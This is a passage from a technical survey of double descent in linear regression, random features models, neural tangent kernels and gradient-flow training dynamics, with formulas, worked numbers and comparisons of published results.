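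average excess risk = average of the sum over i of σ²/(t_i + pσ²/r²),

where t₁, …, t_p are the eigenvalues of XᵀX, including zeros. A new sample can raise these eigenvalues but never lower one, so no term can grow. They also prove that the risk never rises with n for any fixed total penalty above the best one, so a learner who over-regularises is safe from the peak too.

For model size, they assume that the learner sees p random directions of a larger Gaussian input space. With the best penalty for each p, adding a direction never increases the average risk. As in the weak-features model, no direction is expected to be more useful than another. If the features are instead added in order of usefulness, the penalty still removes the peak, but larger models can be worse. For the polynomial example with a = 1.5, the formulas of Hastie and colleagues give the following excess risks, which exclude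 the noise.

| γ = p/n | No penalty | Best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.93 | 4.64 |
| 0.5 | 6.44 | 3.90 |
| 0.9 | 28.1 | 3.69 |
| 1.1 | 28.4 | 3.67 |
| 2 | 4.94 | 3.81 |
| 3.5 | 4.33 | 4.10 |
| 10 | 4.64 | 4.61 |

With the best penalty, the ideal model size is close to the threshold, where unpenalised least squares performs worst. The unpenalised curve would therefore be a poor guide to choosing the model size for a regularised learner.

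The best penalty depends on r² and σ², which are usually unknown. Hastie and colleagues prove that choosing the penalty by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each sample with a model trained on the others, gives the same limiting risk as the best penalty when the features have equal variance and the true weights are random.

The conclusion of the theorem for samples can fail under other assumptions. Nakkiran and colleagues give an example with two inputs, only one of which is active in each sample. The first is active 98% of the time, and its label is always 1. When the second is active, the label is 20 or −20 at random. Even with the best penalty, the average test error rises from below 8.157 with one training sample to above 8.179 with two. This happens because ridge applies the same λ to both inputs, although the clean one needs a weak penalty and the noisy one a strong penalty.

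For Gaussian inputs with unequal variances, Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that the best ordinary ridge penalty still prevents the risk from rising with n. They prove this only for a modified penalty that first rescales every direction to variance one, which requires knowing the input covariance. The covariance can be estimated from unlabelled data. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) supports a version of the conjecture with results on the limiting risk, but these results do not settle it for finite samples.

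### When the best penalty is zero or negative

If β points in a random direction, the best penalty is always positive. Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020), in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data Can Be Zero*, found that real data can behave differently. They predicted ten clinical measurements for 64 rats from the activity of 3,116 genes. With 50 randomly chosen genes, cross-validation clearly favoured a positive penalty. With all the genes, the smallest penalty they tried was best for five of the ten.

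Weak features can have the same effect as a ridge penalty. Suppose we add q columns of independent random numbers to X, each with variance λ/q, and take the minimum-norm solution. This solution depends on XXᵀ, to which the new columns add approximately λ times the identity matrix. Ridge regression with total penalty λ adds exactly that, so as q grows, the weights on the original features converge to the ridge solution. In one simulation, adding about 200 random columns brought the weights very close to the ridge solution. In the formula for unequal variances, low-variance directions have a similar effect because they increase k.

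Real data with many low-variance directions may already contain more of this built-in penalty than is needed, and a negative ridge penalty cancels some of it. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) gives a formula for the case where noise features supply a total penalty λ_w. The best additional penalty is then pσ²/r² − λ_w, where p counts only the original features, and it can be zero or negative.

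Kobak and colleagues simulated 64 samples whose features were all weakly correlated with each other and contributed equally to the label, so that β lay along the direction of highest variance. The best penalty became negative above about 600 features, and with 1,000 features its total strength was −150. The smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ is around 550 in that case, so XXᵀ − 150I still has only positive eigenvalues. Near the threshold, the smallest eigenvalue is too close to zero to allow such a negative penalty. With 75 features, the best penalty was still clearly positive.

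Wu and Xu extend the theory to a wide range of alignments in *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (2020). They calculate the limiting risk for penalties that weight directions differently, and use it to justify negative ridge penalties. The effect is milder in the hidden-variable model of Hastie and colleagues, where the best penalty only shrinks to zero at large γ, even with noisy labels, because the measurement noise in the features already regularises the fit.

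### Principal component regression

Ridge regression shrinks the weak directions of the training data, while principal component regression drops them and fits only the j directions in which the training inputs vary most. For Gaussian features of equal variance, the risk of principal component regression has no double descent in j. By the symmetry argument used earlier, each added direction lowers the average bias by r²/p. It also raises the variance by σ²/(ns), where s is the variance of the training inputs along that direction. Directions are added in order of decreasing s, so each one raises the variance by more than the last but lowers the bias by the same amount, and once the risk starts to rise it can't fall again.

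The best rule is to keep the directions with s above σ²γ/r², which is also the best ridge penalty. With r² = 5, σ² = 1 and p = n, this keeps about 72% of the directions and gives an excess risk of 2.37, compared with 1.79 for ridge. If the learner keeps all n directions at p = n, the method is the same as unpenalised least squares, and the peak returns.

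## Random features at the end of training

A linear regression model has one parameter for each input variable, so it can only grow if the learner's inputs change too. The random features model separates the two numbers. It is a two-layer network with d inputs and N neurons. Neuron i has a random weight vector θᵢ that stays fixed during training. It computes θᵢ·x/√d and applies a nonlinear function φ, called the activation. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. The network's output is a weighted sum over the neurons:

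f(x) = a₁φ(θ₁·x/√d) + … + a_Nφ(θ_N·x/√d).

Training adjusts only the output weights a, minimising the average squared error on n samples plus a ridge penalty (Nλ/d)‖a‖². This is ridge regression on N features, so the interpolation threshold is at N = n. With d = 100 inputs and n = 300 samples, for example, we can raise N from 10 to a million without changing the inputs, the data or the true rule. In the proportional limit, the curve depends on the ratios N/d and n/d.

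### The theorem

Mei and Montanari assume that the inputs x and the neurons' weight vectors are uniformly distributed on a sphere of radius √d. In the simplest case, the label is a linear function of x plus noise of variance σ², and the linear function's coefficient vector has squared length r². The activation can be any function that has a derivative almost everywhere and grows at most exponentially, which includes all the common ones.

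The activation φ affects the error only through two numbers. The linear coefficient μ₁ is the average of Gφ(G), where G is a standard Gaussian variable. The nonlinear coefficient μ⋆ is the standard deviation of what remains of φ(G) after subtracting its best linear approximation. For the ReLU, μ₁ is 0.5 and μ⋆ is about 0.30. The curve depends on their squared ratio ζ² = μ₁²/μ⋆², which is about 2.75 for the ReLU.

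For a general penalty, the formula involves two coupled equations and a ratio of long polynomials. It simplifies a great deal when the penalty vanishes. Let q be the smaller of N/d and n/d, and let κ be the number between 0 and 1 that solves

κ/(1 − κ) = ζ²(q − κ).

With the noise excluded, the limiting error is then

excess risk = r²(1 − κ) + [σ² + r²(1 − κ)] N/(n − N) for N < n,

excess risk = R∞ + [σ² + r²(1 − κ)] n/(N − n) for N > n,

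where R∞ is the excess risk at infinite width,

R∞ = [r²(1 − κ)² + σ²κ²d/n] / (1 − κ²d/n).

Below the threshold, κ is the fraction of the signal that N random features could represent with unlimited data. The formula is the same as for linear regression with missing features, and the part of the signal that the features can't represent again acts as label noise. Above the threshold, κ doesn't depend on N and is the fraction of each true weight that an infinitely wide model recovers from n samples.

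The next table uses the ReLU with three samples per input (n = 3d) and r² = 1.

| N/n | κ | Excess risk, no noise | Excess risk, σ² = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.84 | 1.63 | 3.43 |
| 1.1 | 0.86 | 1.48 | 3.54 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.044 | 0.13 |
| no limit | 0.86 | 0.028 | 0.092 |

In both columns, the error falls, peaks at N = n and falls again, and the largest model has the lowest error. The learner always has access to all the relevant inputs, and no assumption about the order of the features is needed. The peak appears even without noise because a limited number of random features can't represent even a linear function exactly. A random features model is an inefficient way to learn a linear rule. Ordinary least squares on the d inputs would have no error in the noiseless column,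 since there are more samples than inputs.

### When infinite width is best

Above the threshold, N appears only in the factor n/(N − n), so the excess risk falls with every added neuron. Mei and Montanari prove that the bias and the variance each fall as well. In equal-variance linear regression, by contrast, the bias rises past the threshold.

Whether the widest model also beats every narrow one depends on the noise and the penalty. Suppose there is one sample per input and the noise variance is five times the signal. An infinitely wide ReLU model with vanishing penalty then has an excess risk of about 2.5r², which is worse than the r² of a model with almost no neurons.

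A suitable penalty helps here, and the infinitely wide model already contains part of it. The model makes the same predictions as ridge regression on the d inputs with a total penalty of d/ζ², which is about 0.36d for the ReLU. Mei and Montanari call this self-induced regularisation. As shown earlier, the best total penalty for linear regression on d inputs is dσ²/r². If r²/σ² is above ζ², the built-in penalty already exceeds the best one, and any further penalty increases the error. If r²/σ² is below ζ², adding the difference between the two penalties minimises the error. Mei and Montanari prove that such a critical signal-to-noise ratio exists, and their expression for it simplifies to ζ². A ReLU model therefore does best with a vanishing added penalty once r²/σ² exceeds about 2.75.

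In the cases they plot, the lowest error over all widths and penalties occurs at infinite width, and choosing the best penalty for each width removes the peak. They observe both results in the curves but do not prove them in general.

### Gaussian equivalence

Mei and Montanari also prove that a simpler model has the same limiting error. In this model, the feature φ(θᵢ·x/√d) is replaced by

μ₀ + μ₁θᵢ·x/√d + μ⋆w,

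where μ₀ is the average of φ(G) and w is a standard Gaussian number drawn independently for every neuron and every sample. For the ReLU, each feature becomes roughly 0.40 plus 0.5 times the linear part plus 0.30 times pure noise.

This replacement is called Gaussian equivalence. The real feature contains no noise, because its nonlinear remainder is a fixed function of x. But like the noise that replaces it, the remainder has mean zero and variance μ⋆² and is uncorrelated with the linear part. Random weight vectors in many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the remainders of two different neurons have a correlation of only about 1/d. Mei and Montanari offer this as a heuristic explanation, while their proof relies on the full error calculation.

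If the number of samples is proportional to d, a learner also has too little data to use the remainder. When d = 100, there are about 5,000 different quadratic terms, and a few hundred samples can't determine their weights.

If the true rule has a nonlinear part of variance F², the model learns none of it, and that part acts like added noise. In the formulas, σ² becomes σ² + F², and the excess risk increases by a further F². In simulations with 100 inputs and 300 samples, Mei and Montanari compared the noiseless rule x₁ + (x₁² − 1)/2 with the linear rule x₁ plus noise of variance 0.5. The test errors, noise included, were nearly the same. The theorem assumes that the nonlinear part is a random Gaussian function, but these experiments suggest that fixed functions behave similarly.

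The equivalent model has the same structure as the earlier linear model with hidden variables. The d inputs are the hidden variables and the neurons are noisy measurements of them, so the error keeps falling past the threshold for the same reason.

### How the proof works

The ridge solution for the weights a has an explicit formula, which gives the excess risk in terms of the inputs, the neurons' weight vectors, the noise and the true weights. Neither the inputs nor the neurons have a preferred direction, so the risk depends on the true weights only through their length. Averaging over their direction and the noise leaves three traces of products of random matrices. Hastie and colleagues had already calculated the variance part in special cases with vanishing penalty, but the bias part requires the other traces.

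Mei and Montanari obtain all three from a single determinant. They build a square matrix with one row for each neuron and one for each sample, place the features in the off-diagonal blocks, and add five adjustable numbers. The derivative of the log-determinant with respect to each number is the trace of the product of the inverse matrix and the matrix that the number multiplies. Each trace in the excess risk is therefore a first or second derivative of the log-determinant.

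The log-determinant is calculated by shifting the matrix by a complex number ξ and studying the diagonal of the shifted matrix's inverse. Removing one neuron's row and column gives an expression for that neuron's diagonal entry in terms of the remaining matrix. In a large matrix, this expression hardly fluctuates and depends only on averages over the diagonal. Removing one sample gives a second expression, so there are two equations for two unknown averages.

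The removed neuron statistically depends on the rest of the matrix because its features use the same inputs. Mei and Montanari therefore split each of the other vectors into a part along the removed neuron's weight vector and a part perpendicular to it. They treat the part along it explicitly, since it carries most of the dependence, and can use independence for the perpendicular parts.

Integrating over ξ then recovers the log-determinant, and differentiating it gives the excess risk. The last step evaluates the result at a point whose distance from the real axis is proportional to √λ. The eigenvalues of the matrix lie on the real axis, so the argument works only for a positive penalty λ, and the formulas for vanishing penalty are limits of the result as λ → 0.

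### Which source of randomness makes the peak

The fitted network depends on three sources of randomness: the training inputs, the label noise and the random first-layer weights. Several groups have calculated how much each contributes to the peak, and their conclusions seem to conflict.

Mei and Montanari average only over the label noise. They call what remains after this averaging the bias, and find that both bias and variance diverge at N = n.

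d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020), in *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, separate the sources one after another. They first remove the variance due to label noise, then the variance due to the initial weights, and finally the variance due to the choice of training inputs. The first two diverge at the threshold. The third and the remaining bias stay finite, and with vanishing penalty they are constant beyond the threshold. They conclude that label noise and initial weights cause the peak. Their calculation uses the unproved replica method, and it matches simulations with 200 inputs very closely.

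*Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Adlam and Pennington, 2020) shows that the variance attributed to each source of randomness depends on the order in which we average over the sources. For example, suppose a prediction is the product of two independent random signs, S and T, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Its variance is 1. If we average over T first, the result is zero for either value of S, so all the variance seems to come from T. If we average over S first, it all seems to come from S. Neither sign explains any variance on its own, and all of it comes from their interaction.

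Adlam and Pennington avoid choosing an order by giving every combination of sources its own term. The term for the inputs alone is the variance of the prediction after averaging over everything else, and the term for the weights alone is defined the same way. The interaction term is the variance that the two explain together, minus what each explains alone. They prove that this is the only decomposition that treats all sources alike and stays consistent when some of them are averaged out. The same terms appear in the analysis of variance (ANOVA), which Lin and Dobriban apply to the same question in *What causes the test error?* (2020).

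For random features with vanishing penalty, only two terms diverge at N = n. One is the interaction between inputs and weights, and the other is the interaction among inputs, weights and label noise. The bias, averaged over all three, stays finite and never increases with width. The earlier results then differ only in how they group the terms.

| Calculation | Name of the quantity | Terms it contains | At N = n |
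|---|---|---|---|
| Mei and Montanari | bias | bias, inputs, weights, inputs × weights | diverges |
| Mei and Montanari | variance | all terms with label noise | diverges |
| d'Ascoli and colleagues | noise variance | all terms with label noise | diverges |
| d'Ascoli and colleagues | initialisation variance | weights, inputs × weights | diverges |
| d'Ascoli and colleagues | sampling variance | inputs | finite |

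The calculations agree on the error itself. Label noise raises the peak, but the peak occurs without it. The "initialisation variance" diverges only because it includes the interaction between initialisation and inputs. Decomposing the variance in a different order would have assigned that interaction to sampling.

Linear regression on a fixed set of features has no initial weights, so this account doesn't apply to its peak.

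### Averaging several networks

If the peak comes from an interaction, averaging over either source should remove it. Suppose we train K networks on the same data, each with its own random first layer, and average their predictions. In the calculation of d'Ascoli and colleagues, the error of the average is 1/K times the error of one network plus (1 − 1/K) times the error of an infinite ensemble. Beyond the threshold, the infinite ensemble has the same error as a single infinitely wide network. Combining this with the formula for vanishing penalty gives, for N > n,

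excess risk = R∞ + [σ² + r²(1 − κ)] n/(K(N − n)).

The term responsible for the peak shrinks by a factor of K. At N = n the term remains infinite for any finite K, but the peak becomes narrower. With a small positive penalty, the peak is finite and becomes lower.

For example, take 100 inputs, 300 samples, no noise and r² = 1. One ReLU network with 330 neurons has an excess risk of 1.48. Averaging ten such networks reduces it to 0.17, and a single network with all 3,300 neurons reduces it to 0.042. Near the threshold, however, combining neurons into one network can raise the risk. With 300 samples, two networks of 150 neurons each are well below the threshold, while one network of 300 neurons is exactly on the peak.

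Adlam and Pennington also consider averaging models trained on several independent datasets, a form of bagging. Both divergent terms shrink in proportion to the number of datasets, as they do with the number of weight draws. For a fixed total number of trained models, they find that drawing new weights is usually more efficient at small widths and drawing new data at large widths. The practical drawback of using independent datasets is that a learner who had them could instead train one model on all the data.

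d'Ascoli and colleagues tested their predictions on five-layer networks that classified images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. When they scaled the networks so that the weights hardly moved during training, the error of an average over 20 networks was roughly flat beyond the threshold, as in the random features model. With more movement, the averaged error dipped near the threshold and then rose.

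### A second peak when samples equal inputs

For a fixed width, the curve over the number of samples can have two peaks. In *Triple descent and the two kinds of overfitting*, d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli find one at n = N and another at n = d, where linear regression on the raw inputs would peak.

The second peak comes from the denominator in the formula for R∞, 1 − κ²d/n, which is small when n is close to d and κ is close to 1. A nearly linear activation has a large ζ² and therefore a small built-in penalty, which lets κ come close to 1. With a strongly nonlinear activation, the built-in penalty keeps κ well below 1 at n = d and flattens the peak.

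d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli measure linearity by the ratio of μ₁² to the average of φ(G)². It is 0 for the absolute value, 0.5 for the ReLU, about 0.92 for the S-shaped function tanh and 1 for a linear function. With ten neurons per input, they see both peaks when this ratio is above about 0.8 and the noise variance exceeds the signal.

The vanishing-penalty formula gives the following excess risks for ten neurons per input, r² = 1 and noise of variance 5.

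| Samples per input, n/d | tanh | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 7.0 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| 10 | no finite limit | no finite limit |

With tanh, the error rises to a peak near n = d, falls, and then rises again towards n = N. With ReLU, it rises from n = d/2 to n = N. If the noise variance is only 0.5, the tanh error is almost flat up to n = d and has fallen to 0.46 at n = 3d, so only the peak at n = N is visible.

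Remedies also affect the two peaks differently. The peak at n = d comes only from label noise. Averaging over networks barely changes it, because averaging removes the term with n/(N − n) and leaves R∞. A small ridge penalty also has little effect, since the activation already supplies a larger one. During training, the peak at n = d forms earlier than the one at n = N.

d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli found the same two lines of high error in three-layer tanh networks trained by gradient descent on noisy labels from another network. When they replaced the Gaussian inputs of the random features model with small images of handwritten digits, both peaks stayed in place.

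### Neural tangent kernels

The random features model leaves the first layer untrained, but we can train that layer too and keep the model approximately linear if its weights move only slightly. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2023) explains that a network near its initial weights is approximately a linear model whose features are the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight. The derivatives for the second layer are the random features φ(θᵢ·x/√d). Those for the first layer add d more features per neuron, each one coordinate of the input multiplied by the slope of the activation. The inner product of two inputs' feature vectors is called the neural tangent kernel, and regression with these features is called neural tangent kernel regression.

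This model has N(d + 1) parameters, so it can fit n samples once N is about n/d. The second-layer features alone reach their threshold at a much larger width, N = n. If d is proportional to n, the model has of order n² parameters at that width. Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel in High Dimensions*, therefore expected unusual behaviour at both widths.

Adlam and Pennington derived the exact limiting error for width N proportional to the number of training examples n. They found that the error can rise again near N = n, deep in the overparameterised region, forming a hump of finite height. In this limit, the first-layer features contribute a linear kernel plus a constant on the diagonal, which acts as a ridge penalty on the second-layer features. When they reduced the first layer's contribution, the hump grew until it resembled the sharp peak of the random features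 model.

Their formula doesn't cover the narrower networks near the ordinary threshold, so they used simulations to show both peaks on one curve. With 24,000 samples and 3,000 inputs, the error peaked at about 8 neurons and had a second hump near 24,000 neurons, or 72 million parameters. The error also peaked twice when they trained both layers by gradient descent on 6,000 samples with 750 inputs. The lowest error was often at infinite width, but in one noisy example it lay between the two peaks, so widening a network could increase its error even far beyond the ordinary threshold.

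### Kernel regression with many more samples than inputs

At infinite width, random features regression becomes kernel regression, and only the number of samples, n, and the number of inputs, d, can still vary. Mei and Montanari describe an earlier result for the case where n grows as a power of d. If n lies well between dᵏ and dᵏ⁺¹, the infinitely wide model can fit only the part of the target that is a polynomial of degree k. It learns the linear part when n is of order d, the quadratic part when n is of order d², and so on.

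Each of these stages could have its own peak. There are about d²/2 quadratic terms, and fitting the quadratic part when n is near that number resembles fitting the linear part at n = d. The higher-degree parts of the activation again act as a ridge penalty, so any peak may be low. *Triple descent and the two kinds of overfitting* reports that Liang, Rakhlin and Zhai proved an upper bound on the error with peaks at n = d, d², d³ and so on. The error itself may not have these peaks.

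### Random Fourier series

The results for random features rely on random weights and inputs with no preferred direction. In *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models*, Xu, Shen and Zhao (2026) prove a full model-wise curve for far more structured features. A signal consists of D waves of different frequencies. The learner measures it at about n randomly chosen points out of D evenly spaced ones, and fits about p randomly chosen waves out of the D. The waves are fixed, so the features are random only because of these two choices. The signal's true weights are random with average squared length 1, and the total noise has variance σ².

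Write u = n/D and v = p/D. As the sizes grow with these ratios fixed, the excess risk, with the noise excluded, converges to

1 − 2v + (1 + σ²) v(1 − v)/(u − v) for p < n,

1 − 2u + (1 + σ²) u(1 − u)/(v − u) for p > n,

and it is infinite at p = n, even without noise. Belkin and colleagues had proved the noiseless case for p ≥ n in their paper on weak features. Xu and colleagues add the noise and the whole underparameterised side. For finite sizes, they also give an exact expression for each choice of points and waves, in terms of the eigenvalues of a matrix.

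With noiseless measurements at 80% of the points, the excess risk falls from 1 to 0.8 when the model contains 40% of the waves, diverges at 80%, and falls to 0.2 when it contains all of them. The first descent occurs only if n/D is greater than (1 + σ²)/2, so without noise the learner must measure more than half of the points. Otherwise the risk rises from the start until it reaches the peak.

Xu and colleagues compare the lowest risks on the two sides of the threshold and describe a transition that depends on both the noise and the number of samples. Their formulas give a simpler rule. If the total noise is smaller than the signal (σ² < 1), the model with all D waves has the lowest risk for every n. If the noise is larger than the signal, no model has lower risk than predicting zero.

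## Linear regression followed through training time

The curves so far describe models at the end of training. For least squares trained by gradient flow, we can also write the error at every earlier time in closed form. The components of the weights along the principal directions of the training inputs evolve independently, so we can solve for one component at a time and combine the results.

### One direction

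Let the loss be half the average squared error, and let the weights start at zero. Consider a direction along which the training inputs have variance s. Let β be the true weight along it, and let δ be the error that label noise leaves in the fully trained weight. As before, δ has variance σ²/(ns). The fitted weight w changes at the rate s(β + δ − w), so

w(t) = (β + δ)(1 − e^(−st)),

β − w(t) = βe^(−st) − δ(1 − e^(−st)).

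The first term in the second line is signal that the learner has not yet picked up, and it shrinks to zero. The second term is fitted noise, which grows from zero to δ. Squaring the difference and averaging over the noise removes the product of the two terms. If the direction contributes a to the excess risk before training and b after training, its contribution at time t is

a e^(−2st) + b(1 − e^(−st))².

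With u = e^(−st), this becomes au² + b(1 − u)², a parabola in u. As training proceeds, u falls from 1 toward 0 and passes the parabola's only minimum at u = b/(a + b). The contribution starts at a, falls to ab/(a + b) at time t = ln(1 + a/b)/s, and then rises toward b. Changing the rate s only stretches or compresses this curve in time.

If several directions share the same rate, their contributions add up to a curve of the same form, with one minimum, so two descents require at least two rates.

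### Two rates

Suppose one group of directions learns at rate s = 1, with a = 1 and b = 0.5 in total. Another group learns a thousand times more slowly, at s = 0.001, with a = 1 and b = 0.1.

| Time t | Fast group | Slow group | Excess risk (noise excluded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.1 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
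| 2,400 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.59 |
| no limit | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The excess risk first falls because the fast group learns its signal, then rises because that group fits noise. It falls again when the slow group learns. Someone who stops training when the error no longer improves could easily miss the second descent. The risk does not drop below its first minimum until about t = 93, roughly 85 times as long as it took to reach that minimum.

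Even with two rates, the rise disappears for these values of a and b if the slow rate is above about 0.05, because the slow group then learns quickly enough to offset the fast group's overfitting. When the rates are far apart, the second minimum is lower than the first if a²/(a + b) for the slow group exceeds b²/(a + b) for the fast group. Here the two values are 0.91 and 0.17.

Linear regression can produce the numbers in the table. Suppose the noise variance σ² is 5 and there are two groups of features, 0.1n with variance 1 and 0.02n with variance 0.001. Each group carries a signal of variance 1. If we treat the sample covariance as equal to the population covariance, each feature ends with a noise contribution of σ²/n = 5/n, so the groups' noise contributions end at 0.5 and 0.1.

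This model has 0.12 features per sample, far below the interpolation threshold. Its training error falls from 7 to 4.4 and never approaches zero, which matters for the later discussion of effective model complexity.

Treating the two covariances as equal somewhat underestimates the error. The exact limit after training is σ²γ/(1 − γ), which is 0.68 at γ = 0.12, while the approximation gives 0.60. Between the two descents, the learner has in effect fitted only the fast features, and the earlier formula for missing features gives an error of 1.67, compared with 1.5 from the simple sum.

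### Equal variances give one descent

Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, calculated the full time course for independent inputs of equal variance and random true weights. In the proportional limit, with the noise excluded and the inputs scaled to variance one,

excess risk at time t = average over s of [r²e^(−2st) + (σ²γ/s)(1 − e^(−st))²].

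The average runs over all p eigenvalues s of XᵀX/n, including the zeros that appear when p exceeds n. Training does not change the error along the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are zero.

The model does learn the directions of these inputs at many different rates, but only because a finite sample covers some directions better than others. Every direction carries the same signal on average, while the final noise is proportional to 1/s. The slowest directions are therefore the noisiest, and learning them late in training mostly adds error.

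Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, report that noise of equal strength in all directions gives no epoch-wise double descent at any noise level or ratio p/n. This also follows from the formula, whose derivative in t is a sum of exponentials with positive coefficients on the terms e^(−st) and negative coefficients on the terms e^(−2st). If we sort the terms by decay rate, the net coefficients are positive up to a certain rate and negative beyond it, by the Marchenko–Pastur law. A sum of exponentials cannot cross zero more often than its sorted coefficients change sign, so the risk changes direction only once.

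Overtraining, the rise in error after the best stopping time, is worst at p = n, for the same reason that the model-wise peak occurs there. With r² = 5 and σ² = 1, the excess risk at p = n has its minimum of 1.84 near t = 3. It then climbs to 6.3 at t = 100 and 66 at t = 10,000, and keeps growing in proportion to √t. The rise is limited at p = n/2 and p = 2n.

Early stopping removes most of this damage. The best ridge penalty, λ = σ²γ/r², keeps a fraction s/(s + λ) of each weight, which minimises the error in that direction. To match it, training would have to stop at a separate time for each direction, ln(1 + s/λ)/s. A single stopping time does nearly as well, with an excess risk of 1.84 at p = n, compared with 1.79 for the best penalty. Advani and Saxe found that the total errors of the two methods differed by less than 3% at this signal-to-noise ratio, whatever the ratio of samples to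 inputs. When the noise and the true weights are Gaussian, no method has a lower average error than the best ridge penalty.

The same expression shows that cleaner data justify longer training. The best stopping time grows roughly as the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio.

Both the formula and the success of early stopping require small starting weights. If the learner starts from random weights of squared length r₀², training does not change their components in directions without data. For p > n, these components add r₀²(1 − n/p) to the excess risk, however long training lasts.

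The training error never rises, because the part of it that the learner can remove decays as e^(−2st) in each direction. For p > n, the time needed to reduce the training error to a given small value grows only logarithmically with the noise variance. Advani and Saxe suggest this may help explain why neural networks memorise random labels almost as quickly as correct ones.

They also simulated two-layer ReLU networks learning from 300 noisy examples labelled by another network with 30 hidden neurons. When they trained only the output weights, overtraining was worst near 300 neurons. When they trained both layers, it was worst near 300 total weights, although the error appeared to level off instead of diverging. With early stopping, very wide networks did best in both cases, even with more than 10,000 neurons. Experiments on images of handwritten sevens and nines showed the same tendencies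 less clearly, partly because the training runs were much shorter.

### Slow directions that carry useful signal

A second descent occurs only if the slow directions contain enough signal to outweigh the noise that comes with learning them. Three models satisfy this condition in different ways.

*Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (Heckel and Yilmaz, 2020) gives the features different variances. A feature with variance v and true weight β contributes a = vβ² to the test error before training and b = σ²/n after it, and training fits its weight at a rate proportional to v. Training therefore fits a low-variance feature slowly, but if its true weight is large, the feature can carry as much signal as any other, with no more noise. The two-rate example above is of this kind.

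For independent Gaussian features and many more samples than features, Heckel and Yilmaz prove that the true risk is close to the sum of these one-feature curves. Their bound on the difference shrinks as the number of samples per feature grows, but it increases with the square of the ratio between the fastest and slowest rates, so the guarantee is weakest where the two descents are furthest apart. In the two-rate example, the squared ratio is a million.

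Their simulations suggest that the sum is much more accurate than the bound implies. They used 600 features with variance 1 and true weight 1, and 100 features with variance 0.01 and true weight 10. With 4,200 samples, the sum was close to the simulated risk but slightly too low, and it was closer with 7,000 samples.

Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics*, also use features of unequal variance, but allow the number of features to be comparable to the number of samples. A "teacher" computes the labels from hidden Gaussian variables, and a "student" sees those variables after a fixed linear transformation that stretches some directions and shrinks others. If the teacher's output has variance one,

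excess risk = 1 + Q − 2R,

where Q is the variance of the student's output and R is its covariance with the teacher's output. During overfitting, the student's output grows without becoming much better aligned with the teacher's, so Q increases by more than 2R.

Pezeshki and colleagues derive exact expressions for R and Q as functions of time for any invertible transformation, but evaluating them requires the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the actual training inputs. They avoid this by studying a transformation with only two strengths, for which they obtain a closed formula. This formula has weaker support because it relies on the replica method and treats training for time t as ridge regression with penalty 1/t (for a step size of one).

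Ridge regression with that penalty leaves a fraction 1/(1 + st) of each weight unlearned, while gradient flow leaves e^(−st). At st = 3, these fractions are 25% and about 5%. The formula can therefore reproduce the order of events, but makes the later part of each stage too slow.

On the other hand, it includes an effect that the simple sum omits. Whatever part of the labels one group of features has not yet explained acts as noise for the other group. This effect raised the middle stage of the example from 1.5 to 1.67. Pezeshki and colleagues simulated 100 inputs and 150 samples, and the results closely matched both their exact and approximate formulas. Double descent appeared when the two strengths differed by a factor of 100. In their equations, the learning rate depends on the square of the strength, so the rates differed by a factor of 10,000.

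Stephenson and Lee keep the inputs at equal variance and change the noise. They assume that label noise affects only directions whose eigenvalue s is at least 1, the average, and leaves the slower directions clean. Late training then removes bias without adding noise. Double descent occurs only near p = n, where the eigenvalues extend down to zero and some of the clean directions are very slow.

The formula gives two critical noise levels. Below the lower level, the risk never rises during training. Between the two levels, the risk falls, rises and falls again, and it is lowest at the end of training. Above the higher level, the risk still descends twice, but the first minimum is lower, so early stopping is best.

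When p = n and the steps are infinitely small, the critical values of σ², the noise variance in the affected directions, are about 1.8r² and 3.5r². For example, with r² = 1 and σ² = 3, the excess risk starts at 1, falls to 0.74, rises to 0.87 and finally falls to 0.65.

This model's weak point is its assumption about the noise. Stephenson and Lee argue informally that randomly changing some labels does not affect all directions equally, but they do not derive the sharp cut-off at s = 1. They leave open which noise model best describes deep networks trained on partly wrong labels.

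| Model | Inputs | Label noise | Support for the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advani and Saxe | equal variance, any p/n | same in all directions | exact in the proportional limit; one descent |
| Heckel and Yilmaz | unequal variances, p much smaller than n | same in all directions | theorem with an error bound |
| Pezeshki and colleagues | two variances, any p/n | same in all directions | exact for given training inputs; the closed formula is approximate |
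| Stephenson and Lee | equal variance, any p/n | only in fast directions | calculated in the proportional limit for the assumed noise |

Borkar (2025), in *A Dynamic View of the Double Descent*, also starts from two time scales. He applies the theory of differential equations with fast and slow variables to gradient descent and presents the result as a plausible explanation of double descent.

### Changing the step sizes

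If the second descent occurs because some features' contributions to the risk reach their minimum later than others, making the minima coincide should remove it. This requires a separate step size for each feature. Every contribution then falls until the same time and rises afterward, so the total has a single minimum. Heckel and Yilmaz prove that these step sizes also give the lowest possible early-stopped risk in their sum formula.

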